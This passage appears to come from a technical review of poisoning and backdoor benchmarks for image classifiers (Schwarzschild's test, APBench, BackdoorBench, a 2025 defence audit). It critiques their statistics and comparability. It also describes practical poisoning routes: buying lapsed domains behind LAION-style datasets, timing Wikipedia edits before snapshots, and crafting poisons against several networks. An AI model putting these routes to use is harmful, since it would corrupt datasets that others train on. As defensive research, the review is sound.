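The mirrored target matters most for physical attacks. An attacker who wants a classifier to miss her car may have one photograph of it, but the deployed system will capture the car from other angles. If flipping the photograph reduces feature collision's success rate from 92% to 7%, the attack works only on that image of the car. To address this, Aghakhani and colleagues crafted poisons jointly against several photographs of the same object. Their success rate on photographs they had not used was 49.56%, over 16 percentage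 points higher than with a single photograph.

Some of the clean-label attacks also changed images visibly. Feature collision had no hard limit on pixel changes, and in one example it made a cat unrecognisable. Convex polytope allowed changes of up to 25.5/255, a tenth of the brightness range, which shows up as heavy noise.

The success of the backdoor attacks depends heavily on the patch's size and design. The hidden-trigger attack succeeded 20% of the time with a 3×3 patch, 33% with 5×5 and 69% with 8×8. The clean-label backdoor's success rate dropped from 86% to 2% when it used the hidden-trigger attack's patch design, shrunk to the same 3×3 size.

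One of their criticisms is less well supported. They argue that success rates "change dramatically" with the choice of classes, and that earlier papers tested only a favourite pair such as frogs and airplanes. On those pairs, feature collision scored 80% and convex polytope 83%, both lower than with random pairs. By this measure, the original papers had not picked classes that made their attacks look more successful, though the gap for convex polytope is small enough to be due to chance.

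### The standard test

The common test fixes the conditions that had varied:

- Attackers may change each pixel value by at most 8/255. Backdoor attackers may use any 5×5 patch.
- A random seed determines the target and base images, so every attack faces the same problems.
- In the transfer-learning version, the victim takes a network trained on CIFAR-100, freezes its features, and trains a new last layer on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, 25 of them poisoned.
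- In the from-scratch version, the victim trains a new network on all 50,000 images, 500 of them poisoned.
- The attacker crafts the poisons on one known ResNet-18. In the white-box transfer test the victim uses that same network, and in the black-box test a VGG11 or a MobileNetV2. The from-scratch score is an average over all three architectures.
- Each score comes from 100 trials.

A parallel test on Tiny ImageNet allows 250 poisons. Its from-scratch version has only 25 trials, because each one requires training a network on 100,000 images.

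| Attack | CIFAR-10 white-box | CIFAR-10 black-box | CIFAR-10 from scratch | Tiny ImageNet white-box | Tiny ImageNet black-box | Tiny ImageNet from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22 | 7 | 1.3 | 49 | 2 | 4 |
| Convex polytope | 33 | 7 | 0.7 | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85 | 8.5 | 2.3 | 100 | 10.5 | 44 |
| Witches' Brew | – | – | 26 | – | – | 32 |
| Clean-label backdoor | 5 | 6.5 | 1.0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
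| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10 | 9.5 | 2.7 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 |

Bullseye Polytope succeeds in 85% of white-box trials on CIFAR-10 and 8.5% of black-box trials. An attacker who knows which pretrained network the victim will reuse is far more likely to succeed than one who has to guess. Attackers may well know this, since many people download the same few networks.

The rules probably exaggerate that gap, because they let the attacker craft poisons on only one network, while a real attacker could train several and make poisons that work on all of them. In a side experiment with 250 poisons among the 2,500 images, using several architectures raised feature collision's black-box success rate from 17% to 69%.

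Witches' Brew is the only attack that works on CIFAR-10 when the victim model is trained from scratch. Its 26% success rate is an average of 45% when the victim also used a ResNet-18, 25% on MobileNetV2 and 8% on VGG11. On Tiny ImageNet, Bullseye Polytope scores higher than Witches' Brew against models trained from scratch, although it almost never succeeded against such models on CIFAR-10. Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that no single ranking of the attacks is possible.

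Some of these figures exist in two versions. A second table in the paper has lower CIFAR-10 transfer scores for every attack except Bullseye Polytope. Feature collision gets 16% white-box instead of 22%, and the hidden-trigger backdoor gets 2% instead of 10%. On the online leaderboard, Schwarzschild and colleagues give feature collision 32% on black-box Tiny ImageNet, but the paper has 2%. These differences don't change the main contrasts, but researchers who claim to beat a benchmark score by a few points should say which version they used.

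The scores are also old. The six attacks date from 2018 to 2020, and the leaderboard lists the same six. New entrants must publish their poisoned data so that others can check a score without crafting the poisons again. This is a good rule, but it makes entering more work.

Later figures for the same attacks often come from different tests. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021) reports a 90% success rate for *Witches' Brew*, which it calls "gradient matching", against models trained from scratch. That is twice the attack's best benchmark figure, but the set-up was different, so it doesn't show that the attack improved. The 90% figure also has a standard error of 6.71 points, which implies only 20 trials.

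### How much of a score is chance

If an attack succeeds in a share $p$ of $N$ independent trials, the standard error of that share is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

The standard error for the 92% baseline with 100 trials is $\sqrt{0.92 \times 0.08 / 100}$, or 2.7 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 87% and 97%. The original papers ran fewer trials, with 30 per experiment for feature collision, 50 for convex polytope, and 10 for the hidden-trigger backdoor (using random class pairs on CIFAR-10).

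The formula fails when an attack never succeeds, because it then gives an error of zero. Schwarzschild and colleagues set $p$ to one half whenever there are fewer than five successes or failures, which gives an error of 5 points for 100 trials and 10 points for 25. This is very cautious, since a true rate above 3% is already unlikely after 0 successes in 100 trials, though the rate could still be as high as 11% after 0 in 25.

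Aghakhani and colleagues cite the Tiny ImageNet result as a lead for their attack, with 44% against 32% for Witches' Brew. In 25 trials each, that is 11 successes against 8. The standard errors are 9.9 and 9.3 points, and the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{9.9^2 + 9.3^2} \approx 13.6$$

so the 12-point lead is smaller than one standard error. Treating the trials as independent, the data fit anything from a 39-point advantage for Bullseye Polytope to a 15-point advantage for Witches' Brew. It would take about 130 trials per attack for a gap of this size to reach two standard errors.

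The two attacks' trials are not independent, however, because the seed gives both attacks the same targets and base images. Some targets are easier than others, and an easy target helps both attacks. It is therefore natural to compare the attacks trial by trial. Only trials in which exactly one attack succeeds count, because the others don't show which attack is better.

Per-target results can make a comparison much sharper. On CIFAR-10, convex polytope's 33% success rate and feature collision's 22% are 1.8 standard errors apart if treated as independent. If convex polytope succeeded on every target that feature collision did and on 11 more, the targets where only one attack succeeded split 11 to 0, which two equally strong attacks would produce about once in a thousand times. If they never succeeded on the same target, the split is 33 to 22, which could easily be luck. The paper reports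 only totals, so readers can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

Even with the most favourable overlap, the shared seeds can't establish that the lead between Bullseye Polytope and Witches' Brew reflects a real difference in strength. The split would be 3 to 0, and two equally strong attacks would produce a split that lopsided, in one direction or the other, a quarter of the time. A benchmark could let readers do this calculation themselves by publishing whether each trial succeeded, which would take no extra computing time.

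### A fixed percentage is not a fixed budget

Poisoning papers usually state the budget as a percentage of the training set. To test whether a percentage is enough, Schwarzschild and colleagues held the poison rate at 1% and increased the size of the dataset, keeping each attack otherwise in its baseline setting.

| Poisons / training images | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
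|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 / 500 | 46 | 100 | 6 | 26 |
| 50 / 5,000 | 63 | 88 | 10 | 50 |
| 500 / 50,000 | 78 | 26 | 92 | 53 |

When the training set grows from 500 to 50,000 images and the poisoned share stays at 1%, convex polytope's success rate falls from 100% to about 25%, while the clean-label backdoor's rises from 6% to 92%. Which attack appears stronger therefore depends on the size of the training set. The backdoor presumably improves because a network needs to see a patch many times before relying on it. Convex polytope's decline is harder to explain, and the paper doesn't offer a reason for it.

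The ranking of two attacks can also change with the number of poisons. In the transfer test, with the dataset held at 2,500 images, raising the number of poisons from 25 to 250 increased feature collision's white-box success rate from 22% to 93%, while convex polytope's rose only from 33% to 49%. Schwarzschild and colleagues describe the gains from a larger budget as "almost always small", which is true of the backdoors but not of feature collision.

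A poisoning budget needs to include at least the number of poisons and the size of the dataset. For clean-label attacks, it should also include the size of the class that the attacker alters, because the 25 poisons in the standard test are 1% of the data but 10% of their class.

### Which budgets are realistic

Whether an attacker could really place 10% of a class depends on where the data comes from. Schwarzschild and colleagues counted how many of the first 100 Google Images results for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes came from the same source. The largest source supplied between 5 images (for frogs) and 14 (for dogs). Dogs were the only class in which one source exceeded 10%, so they consider 25 poisons in 250 images a large budget. With a thousand classes, as in ImageNet, 10% of one class would be 0.01% of the data.

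That assumes an attacker who already owns a popular website. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined what an attacker could buy instead. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images themselves. Some of the addresses are on domains whose registrations have lapsed. Anyone who buys such a domain controls which images later users download from it, but the captions stay the same.

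These researchers estimated that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million images, for $60 a year. The next table shows what $1,000 would buy. The last column multiplies the share by the dataset's size.

| Dataset | Images | Share buyable for $1,000 | Number of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub | 100,000 | at least 0.61% | about 600 |
| CC-3M | 3.3 million | at least 0.08% | about 2,600 |
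| LAION-400M | 408 million | at least 0.05% | about 200,000 |
| COYO-700M | 747 million | at least 0.10% | about 750,000 |

None of these attackers could reach the benchmark's poisoning rate of 1%, which would be four million images in LAION-400M. But all of them could place more than the benchmark's 500 poisons, and most could place many times that number. A test that poisons 1% of CIFAR-10 therefore uses a much higher percentage of poisons, but fewer of them, than a realistic attack on a web-scale dataset.

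To test whether such small shares are enough, Carlini and colleagues replaced some images in their own copy of LAION-400M and used it to train a CLIP model, which learns to match images with text. Poisoning 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, made the model misclassify the chosen image 60% of the time. Poisoning the same number made a filter for explicit content flag a harmless image over 90% of the time. The classification test used one trained model and ten target classes, so if 60% means six out of ten, the standard error is about 15 points. Still, a success rate anywhere near 60% with one image in 400,000 poisoned means that a small poisoned share does not by itself protect a model. Research on language models has also found cases where the number of documents an attacker needs hardly grows with the size of the dataset.

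The researchers also bought some of the lapsed domains and recorded who asked for the images. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. When they checked CC-3M and LAION-400M for domains that had changed hands and now served different images, they found no sign that anyone had carried out the attack. After they reported the problem, six of the ten datasets added checks that detect altered images.

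Attackers can take a different route with Wikipedia, which publishes regular snapshots of all its articles. The snapshot process visits articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can edit a page minutes before the process reaches it. Volunteers may soon undo the edit, but it stays in the snapshot.

The 8/255 limit makes sense when a person looks at each image, since visible tampering would expose the attacker. But nobody inspects every image in a dataset of 400 million, so an attacker there can use much cruder poison than the benchmark allows. Benchmark scores may therefore understate the danger to web-scale models, even though the benchmark overstates the share of data that an attacker could plausibly control.

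### APBench and the attacks on accuracy

Schwarzschild and colleagues left out availability poisoning. In much of the recent work on it, the "attacker" is someone who posts photographs online and wants them to be useless as training data, and the "victim" is a company that collects them without permission. Researchers often call such images unlearnable examples.

*APBench* (Qin, Gao and colleagues, 2023) compares nine of these attacks on supervised classifiers and two on networks that learn without labels. It tests them against eight defences and four common kinds of augmentation, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN (images of house numbers) and a 100-class subset of ImageNet. In the main test, the attacker alters every training image, usually by at most 8/255 per pixel. The score is accuracy on clean test images, so a low number means a successful attack. Without poisoning, a ResNet-18 trained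 on CIFAR-10 reaches 94.3%.

The error-minimising attack (EM) adds a small perturbation to each image that makes it *easier* for a stand-in network to classify. The victim's network then learns to rely on the perturbations instead of what the objects look like, and fails on unperturbed test images. Targeted adversarial poisoning (TAP) instead gives each image features that a trained network associates with another class.

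| Attack | Ordinary training | CutMix | Greyscale | JPEG | Adversarial training | Best of all countermeasures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM | 20.8 | 22.3 | 92.0 | 80.7 | 82.5 | 93.6 |
| TAP | 6.3 | 14.2 | 11.0 | 84.1 | 79.9 | 87.8 |
| Autoregressive noise | 11.7 | 12.6 | 35.2 | 84.8 | 81.2 | 90.1 |
| One-pixel shortcut | 14.7 | 64.7 | 19.9 | 78.5 | 15.0 | 78.5 |
| Hypocritical | 70.4 | 67.1 | 63.4 | 85.2 | 81.5 | 88.4 |

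Most of the attacks work as their designers claimed when the model is trained in the ordinary way. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021), which introduced TAP, claimed that the attack often pushes accuracy below random guessing. Here, TAP reduces accuracy to 6.3% on ten classes, where random guessing would give 10%. The usual augmentations, such as combining parts of different images (CutMix), mostly don't help.

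Saving the images as low-quality JPEGs takes one line of code and undoes much of the damage, bringing accuracy to between 69% and 85% against all nine attacks. It works because compression discards fine detail, which makes up most of the perturbations. Converting to greyscale works extremely well against EM but hardly at all against TAP. Adversarial training, which adds worst-case noise during training, takes far more computing time than JPEG compression but often does no better, and it is useless against the one-pixel shortcut.

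The last column is the one that matters to someone who wants to protect photographs, because a company can try several countermeasures after the photographs are online and keep the best. With the best countermeasure, the company gets at least 86.8% accuracy against eight of the nine attacks and 78.5% against the one-pixel shortcut. For seven of the nine, the best countermeasure is UEraser-Max, which Qin and colleagues designed themselves and which trains on the hardest of several strongly altered copies of each image.

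The comparison also isn't quite even, because training lengths differ. The appendix lists 50 passes through the data for ordinary training, 200 for JPEG and 300 for UEraser-Max. Longer training is unlikely to explain a jump from 21% to 81%, but it could affect smaller differences between countermeasures. The benchmark gives no error margins.

The attacks resist defenses much better on larger images. On the ImageNet subset, training on clean data gives 72.4% accuracy. With EM, accuracy is 2.9% under ordinary training, 31.7% with JPEG and 44.1% with UEraser-Max. Larger perturbations also help the attacker, though they are easier to see. Doubling EM's limit to 16/255 on CIFAR-10 cut the accuracy after JPEG from 80.7% to 56.0%.

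Unlike the targeted attacks, these carry over well to unfamiliar networks. Poison that the researchers crafted with EM on a ResNet-18 held four other architectures to accuracies between 13.6% and 15.6%. The attacks' weak point is the poison rate, as Qin and colleagues found that they lose most of their effect when part of the data is clean. *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously* (2024) tested smaller clean shares on CIFAR-10. Its three attacks left accuracies of 75.6% to 84.2% with 5% clean data, and 87.6% to 91.2% with 20%. *Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024) presents an attack intended to keep working in such mixtures.

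A model trained on a mixture may reach high accuracy even if the protection works, because it can learn from the clean images alone, so it should be compared with a model trained only on the clean part. Five per cent of CIFAR-10 is 2,500 images, and a ResNet-18 that Schwarzschild and colleagues trained from scratch on that many clean images reached 59.7%. The comparison is rough because the training recipes differ, but a gap of at least 16 points suggests that the network learned something from the "unlearnable" images.

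## Benchmarks that set attacks against defences

APBench reports its results in a small grid, with attacks in the rows and defences in the columns. BackdoorBench uses the same layout on a much larger scale for backdoors in image classifiers. Wu and colleagues built it because papers usually compared new methods with only a few earlier ones, on few datasets and networks.

### The size of the grid

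| Version | Attacks / defences in the code | Attacks / defences run | Analysis tools | Reported evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference paper, 2022 | 8 / 9 | 8 / 9 | 5 | up to 8,000 |
| January 2024 | 16 / 27 | 12 / 16 | 18 | 11,492 |
| July 2024 | 20 / 32 | 12 / 16 | 18 | 11,492 |
| Journal article, August 2025 | 20 / 32 | – | 23 | 11,492 |

The often-quoted "20 attacks and 32 defences" therefore describes the software. For the 2024 grid, Wu and colleagues ran 12 attacks against 16 defences at five poison ratios (0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 10%). They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet, and four networks (PreAct-ResNet18, VGG19-BN, ConvNeXt-tiny and the vision transformer ViT-B/16). The total was already 11,492 in January 2024, so it can't include the four attacks they added later that year. Other researchers designed two of those, Adap-Blend and BELT, to get past existing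 defences.

A full grid of this size has 12 × 16 × 5 × 4 × 4 = 15,360 cells, so about a quarter are missing. Wu and colleagues don't explain which ones or why, but two technical limits probably account for some of them:

- Three pruning defences (ANP, EP and BNP) need batch-normalisation layers, which rescale signals inside a network. ConvNeXt-tiny and ViT-B/16 don't have these layers, which rules out 1,440 cells.
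- For clean-label attacks, the size of the target class rules out ratios of 5% and 10% on CIFAR-100, 1% and above on Tiny ImageNet, and at least 10% on GTSRB. For LC and SIG, two clean-label attacks in the grid, that is 768 cells.

Allowing for overlap, these limits explain 2,136 of the 3,868 missing cells. Some of the other runs may have failed. The gap is larger if the total includes runs without a defence, as the 2022 total did.

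### One cell from start to finish

One cell holds the result for BadNets against ABL (anti-backdoor learning), for example on CIFAR-10 with PreAct-ResNet18 at a 10% poison ratio. A researcher fills it using Wu and colleagues' code as follows.

1. She runs a script that draws the trigger, a white 3×3 square in the bottom right corner.
2. The attack script reads its settings from a configuration file, stamps and relabels 5,000 training images, and trains the victim model. It saves the model, the poisoned training set and the triggered test set in one folder.
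3. She gives the folder's name to the defence script. ABL relies on the fact that networks usually learn a trigger faster than they learn what objects look like. It sets aside the 500 training images whose loss (the error that training reduces) falls fastest, and later makes the model unlearn them.
4. The software measures clean accuracy (CA), attack success rate (ASR) and robust accuracy, and combines them into further scores.
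5. The maintainers publish results on a leaderboard and offer the poisoned data and the models for download.

Researchers can reuse the saved folder to test other defences on exactly the same poisoned data, so no defence gains an advantage from the random choice of images. They also don't need to repeat the attack to test a new defence.

With BadNets, Wu and colleagues sometimes saw the loss fall more slowly on poisoned images than on clean ones, contrary to ABL's assumption. They suspect this happens because data augmentation often destroys the small patch.

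### Robust accuracy

A triggered input can't receive both the attacker's label and its true label, so attack success rate (ASR) and robust accuracy (RA) add up to at most 100%. Any remaining triggered inputs receive some other wrong label.

To score how well a defence restores correct predictions, Wu and colleagues define the robust improvement rate (RIR):

$$\text{RIR} = \frac{\max(0, -\Delta_{\text{RA}}) - \max(0, \Delta_{\text{CA}}) + 1}{2}$$

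Each $\Delta$ is the score before the defence minus the score after it, as in the defence effectiveness rate (DER). The next table uses invented numbers for two defences against the same attack.

| | CA (%) | ASR (%) | RA (%) | Other wrong label (%) | DER (%) | RIR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 93 | 90 | 9 | 1 | – | – |
| Defence A | 91 | 2 | 90 | 8 | 93.0 | 89.5 |
| Defence B | 91 | 2 | 50 | 48 | 93.0 | 69.5 |

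The two defences have the same CA, ASR and DER, but the model repaired by defence B still misreads half of the triggered inputs, which could be stop signs with a sticker on them.

Wu and colleagues attribute the larger shortfall in RA on some datasets to their number of classes, but lower clean accuracy (CA) probably explains part of the difference. Even without poisoning, PreAct-ResNet18 misclassifies 42% of Tiny ImageNet's test images and only 6% of CIFAR-10's, and a repaired model is unlikely to do better on stamped images than on clean ones. CA can't explain all of the difference, because the shortfall is larger on GTSRB than on CIFAR-10 even though the network is more accurate on GTSRB. Comparing each model's RA with its CA would separate the two effects better.

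### Which attacks and defences did well

Wu and colleagues use PreAct-ResNet18 and a 5% poison ratio for their overview. Most defences get a high DER against BadNets, but a low DER on all four datasets against Blended, a 2017 attack that mixes a faint second image into the whole photograph. Newer attacks are therefore not always harder to remove.

ANP (adversarial neuron pruning) is a defence that removes neurons that react strongly to small changes in their weights. Wu and colleagues found that it worked well on the three smaller datasets but much less well on Tiny ImageNet. Two other defences, activation clustering and spectral signatures, look for poisoned images in a network's features. Wu and colleagues called these two "not suitable for further usage" in January 2024 but left that verdict out of the July version.

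A low DER can also mean that the attack was already weak. If an attack has an ASR of only 6% and a defence reduces it to 1% without reducing accuracy, DER is 52.5%. A defence that barely affects a strong attack gets about the same score.

### When more poison makes a defence work better

Without a defence, the attack success rate (ASR) usually rises with the poison ratio. The same is true under most defences that filter the training data, because the filter is likely to miss more poisoned images when there are more to find.

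Fine-tuning, fine-pruning, NAD and Neural Cleanse all fine-tune the model on clean images. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate that remains afterwards first rises with the poison ratio and then drops sharply. A defence tested only at a 10% poison ratio may therefore look better than it would at a lower one. In 2022, Wu and colleagues repeated their runs several times, and the curves kept a similar shape despite some fluctuation.

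To explain the drop, they examined LC, the clean-label backdoor from the previous section. Before the defence was applied, the backdoored model correctly classified 99% of the clean fine-tuning images at a 5% poison ratio, but only 92% at 10%. A model that already classifies these images correctly has little to learn from them, so fine-tuning hardly changes its weights. At 10%, fine-tuning changes the weights more, which damages the backdoor.

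The lower accuracy may have a cause specific to clean-label attacks. At a 10% ratio on CIFAR-10, LC alters every training image in the target class. If that class is "airplane", the model never sees an ordinary airplane during training. If it then misclassified most ordinary airplanes, its accuracy on a balanced set of clean images would fall by almost ten points. The measured fall is seven points.

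Two of their other examples have the same problem. ABL's jump from catching no poisoned images at 5% to catching 500 at 10% also comes from LC. The ANP example, in which ANP removed 328 neurons at 5% and 466 at 10%, uses SIG, which adds a faint wave pattern to images of the target class. Wu and colleagues describe the sharp drop in ASR as the general trend for the fine-tuning defences, so it may well occur with dirty-label attacks too, but measurements on LC can't show that their explanation applies to those attacks.

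The choice of which images to poison matters more when few are poisoned. At a 1% poisoning ratio, random selection generally produced stronger attacks than choosing the images that a clean model was least confident about. At 10%, most selection methods gave similar results.

### Networks and settings

In the 2022 grid, BadNets, LC and two other attacks failed to plant a backdoor in EfficientNet-B3. Under the benchmark's basic training recipe, that network reached only 64.69% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, compared with 93.90% for PreAct-ResNet18. Whatever limited its accuracy may also have kept it from learning the trigger, so the failed attacks do not show that the architecture is secure.

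The best defence also depended on the network. Fine-tuning worked best on MobileNetV3-Large, while ANP was the only defence that removed most backdoors from PreAct-ResNet18 and VGG-19. The 2024 version omits EfficientNet-B3, MobileNetV3-Large and DenseNet-161, so readers can't compare these results across versions.

Wu and colleagues suspect that VGG19-BN resists image-dependent triggers better than the other networks in the newer grid because the others' skip connections amplify the backdoor's signal. They fed each network equal numbers of clean and poisoned images and recorded which images activated each neuron most. The most trigger-sensitive neurons in VGG19-BN's layers often responded less selectively to poisoned images than those in the other networks. But the networks differ in many other ways, so a fairer test would compare one network with and without skip connections.

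Settings can change a defence's result as much as the choice of network. NAD has a weight that controls how closely the repaired model must imitate a second network. If the weight is too high, CA falls badly, and if it is too low, the Blended attack still works. ABL and I-BAU, which fine-tunes a model to ignore small patterns that could act as triggers, were much less sensitive to the settings tested. A bad result may therefore be due more to a poor setting than to the defence itself. Still, tuning each defence for each attack would be unrealistic, because a real defender doesn't know the trigger and can't measure ASR.

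### What the grid does not hold constant

Attacks in the same part of the grid poison the same share of the images, but each uses a different kind of trigger. Wu and colleagues found that most triggers change the images little, while those of Input-aware, which generates a different trigger for each image, are often highly visible. Input-aware and WaNet, which slightly warps each image, also require the attacker to control the training process, whereas BadNets and Blended only require changes to the data. A higher ASR for Input-aware than for BadNets therefore doesn't show that it would be the better attack if both had equally visible triggers and the same control over training.

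Many of the columns are also irrelevant to someone who has only a downloaded model. ABL needs the poisoned training set and fine-tuning needs clean images, while CLP, another pruning method, needs only the model.

The experiments behind the grid also use the same trigger in training and testing, but attackers don't have to. When Wu and colleagues varied the trigger's strength for Blended and SIG, stronger triggers at test time generally produced a higher ASR. An attacker could train with a faint trigger to avoid notice and use a stronger one later, so some cells may understate the threat.

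### Which methods get in

Wu and colleagues include a method only if it is easy to implement and reproduce, and is either a classic or from a recent leading conference or journal. They say the excluded methods have many settings and involve randomness because their procedures have several steps, some of which depend on third-party algorithms or rules of thumb.

A conclusion about "most defences" therefore applies only to those that passed this test. A defence that works in half of all runs isn't much use, because the defender usually can't tell whether it worked this time. But an equally erratic attack is still dangerous, because the attacker can craft several sets of poison, try them on a stand-in model and use the best one. Leaving out erratic attacks could therefore make the defences in the grid look stronger than they are.

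### Averages and worst cases

It is tempting to rank defences by their average score over all the attacks. The following invented ASR values show how this can mislead.

| Attack | ASR after defence A (%) | ASR after defence B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 24 |
| 2 | 2 | 28 |
| 3 | 1 | 22 |
| 4 | 88 | 30 |
| Average | 23 | 26 |
| Worst case | 88 | 30 |

Defence A has the better average, but an attacker who knows that the victim uses it can use the leaderboard to choose attack 4, which succeeds 88% of the time. The best attack against defence B succeeds only 30% of the time.

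The average also depends on which attacks the benchmark includes. If it also included two close variants of attack 1 with the same results, defence A's average would fall to about 16%, although the defence would be no safer. Missing results cause a similar problem. If ANP has no results on ConvNeXt-tiny and ViT-B/16, its average covers only the other two networks.

The worst case is the better guide when attackers can choose their attack. But it may come from one unlucky run, so researchers should repeat that experiment before relying on the result. A defence that ruins the model can also score well, unless researchers first exclude defences whose CA is too low. The worst case also covers only the attacks in the grid, and an attacker who designs a new one against the defence may do better. The leaderboard gives separate results for each pair of attack and defence, so readers can look for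 the worst case themselves.

### The benchmark today and its successors

The software published by SCLBD, the lab behind BackdoorBench, doesn't exactly match the benchmark's papers. In November 2025, the front page of the code repository listed 16 attacks and 28 defences, but not the four attacks added to the paper in July 2024. The project's website was further out of date. In December 2025, the list of defences on its start page still ended with DBD, the last of the nine from 2022.

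Wu and colleagues also had to share the model files again after an earlier download link stopped working. The code's licence allows only non-commercial use, so companies have less freedom with it than with the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox or Armory.

Researchers also still use old versions. *Long-Tailed Backdoor Attack Using Dynamic Data Augmentation Operations* (2026), a workshop paper about datasets in which some classes have far fewer images than others, uses code based on the first version of BackdoorBench. The 2022 and 2024 grids use different networks, so readers can't tell which networks were used if a paper reports only "BackdoorBench settings".

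Yu and colleagues (2024) created a successor, BackdoorMBTI, which covers images, text and audio and appeared at the KDD conference in 2025. They argue that earlier benchmarks mostly concentrate on one type of data, and that TrojanZoo in particular is hard to extend to others. Wu and colleagues also plan to add speech, large language models and models that combine images with text to their own benchmark, but their 2025 journal article reports the same 11,492 evaluations as in January 2024.

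## How comparable published defence results are

BackdoorBench tests its defences against the same attacks, but most published results come from papers whose authors chose their own conditions. A November 2025 audit examined how 183 such papers tested their defences. The auditors then ran 16 of the defences themselves.

They collected papers published between 2018 and 2025 at nine leading conferences, four in computer security and five in artificial intelligence. About three-quarters of the papers appeared in 2023 or later. They also added two older defences from outside these conferences, STRIP and fine-pruning, because researchers often use them for comparison.

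### What the papers test

| Practice | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Release source code | about 80% |
| Defend after training | nearly 60% |
| Defend during training | 33% |
| Test on MNIST or CIFAR-10 | over 73% |
| Test on ImageNet-1K | about 20% |
| Report running time | about 5% |
| Report how stealthy the attacks are | 9 of 183 papers |

Most papers use three datasets, one to three kinds of network, and one to five attacks, and compare their method with five or six other defences. Four papers don't compare their method with any other defence.

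The 73% figure is ambiguous. In their conclusion, the auditors write that 73% of defences were tested *only* on MNIST or CIFAR-10. That is hard to reconcile with their own count, because a paper that uses three datasets must include at least one other. The weaker reading, that 73% use at least one of the two, is more plausible.

The attacks are also old. The two most common, BadNets and Blended, both date from 2017. The auditors name SIG as the newest of the five most-tested attacks and date it to 2021, but they cite a method for detecting backdoors instead of the SIG attack, which dates from 2019. ABL, from 2021, is the newest of the five defences that papers most often use for comparison.

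Few papers report how stealthy an attack is, although this affects which defences are likely to work. An attack can be hard to notice in the pixels, in the features a network computes, or in the network's weights. WaNet's slight warping is hard to see in an image but stands out in the features, while Adap-Blend is the other way round. A defence that looks for unusual features may therefore do well against several attacks like WaNet but fail against one like Adap-Blend. The auditors would rather see defences tested on a few attacks that differ in this respect than on many similar ones.

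Defences also need different resources. Many need extra networks, which the defender usually has to train, some need examples of poisoned data, and others need clean images from the original training set. The auditors consider the last requirement unrealistic for someone who downloads a model from a public site, and suggest testing with similar images that were not in the training set.

### When accuracy is missing

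About 65% of the papers from AI conferences report the attack success rate (ASR), and 48% report clean accuracy (CA). For security conferences, the figures are about 80% and 39%. Fewer than half of the papers in either group can therefore report both. If two papers are drawn at random from the AI conferences, the chance that each reports both metrics is at most 23%.

The auditors' own experiments show why omitting CA prevents comparison. AIBD, a 2025 defence that builds on the similarity between backdoors and adversarial examples, had the lowest ASR of any defence tested on CIFAR-100 when 0.5% or 1% of the data was poisoned, at 0.1% or less. It would rank first by ASR alone, even though its CA was about 3%. When CA is missing, readers can't assume a typical loss of accuracy, because losses range from none to almost all of it.

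Some of the missing figures weren't needed. A method that only detects whether a model contains a backdoor doesn't change the model, so there is no new CA to report. Papers on such methods should report detection rates and false alarms instead. The shares above mix these detectors with methods that repair models, and therefore overstate how many papers left out figures they should have reported.

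The ASR *before* the defence matters too, and the auditors found that many papers omit it. On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, their undefended models had an average ASR of 97% for BadNets and 48% for WaNet. A defence that reduced both to 40% would remove more than half of the BadNets ASR but only a sixth of the WaNet ASR.

### Running the defences again

The auditors used three datasets (MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K) and four architectures (ResNet-18, VGG-19, DenseNet-121 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16). They ran five attacks: the older BadNets, Blended and WaNet; AdvDoor, which uses a single faint pattern that already misleads ordinary networks; and Narcissus, a clean-label backdoor from 2023. They used poison rates of 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%, and also did runs on unpoisoned data.

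Their paper gives the number of defences as 15 in some places and 16 in others. Its table of defences has 15 rows but names 16 methods, because two share a row. The auditors tested three of the 16 (Neural Cleanse, Unicorn and BAN) as detectors of backdoored models, so CA and ASR comparisons cover at most 13 methods.

The 2,798 successful runs took more than 170 days of computing time, or about an hour and a half each. That total excludes Neural Cleanse, Unicorn and any runs that timed out.

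The two defences that did consistently well on MNIST were NAD, a fine-tuning method, and PDB, which plants its own harmless backdoor during training to override the attacker's. Both kept CA between about 92% and 99% and cut ASR to roughly 10–18%. The next table shows results on the larger datasets at a 5% poison rate, averaged over attacks and networks.

| Defence | CIFAR-100 CA (%) | CIFAR-100 ASR (%) | ImageNet-1K CA (%) | ImageNet-1K ASR (%) |
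|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAD | 61.8 | 20.5 | 0.1 | 50.0 |
| PDB | 62.2 | 22.0 | did not finish | did not finish |
| Trap and Replace (confines the backdoor to part of the network, then replaces that part) | 53.3 | 17.9 | 14.4 | 11.0 |
| I-BAU | 38.6 | 25.9 | 1.7 | 4.4 |
| Spectral signatures | 55.0 | 79.6 | 15.5 | 97.7 |
| BadExpert (uses a copy of the backdoor to screen inputs) | 82.2 | 87.9 | 76.9 | 69.0 |
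| Metasift (searches the training data for a clean subset) | 12.2 | 47.5 | 71.1 | 0.5 |

Only Metasift combined a high CA with a near-zero ASR on ImageNet-1K. The other defences either left the backdoor in place or severely reduced the model's accuracy. The auditors conclude that only Metasift scales to large datasets, but its CA on CIFAR-100 was 12%, the worst in this table, so it would have been a poor choice for a defender with a mid-sized dataset.

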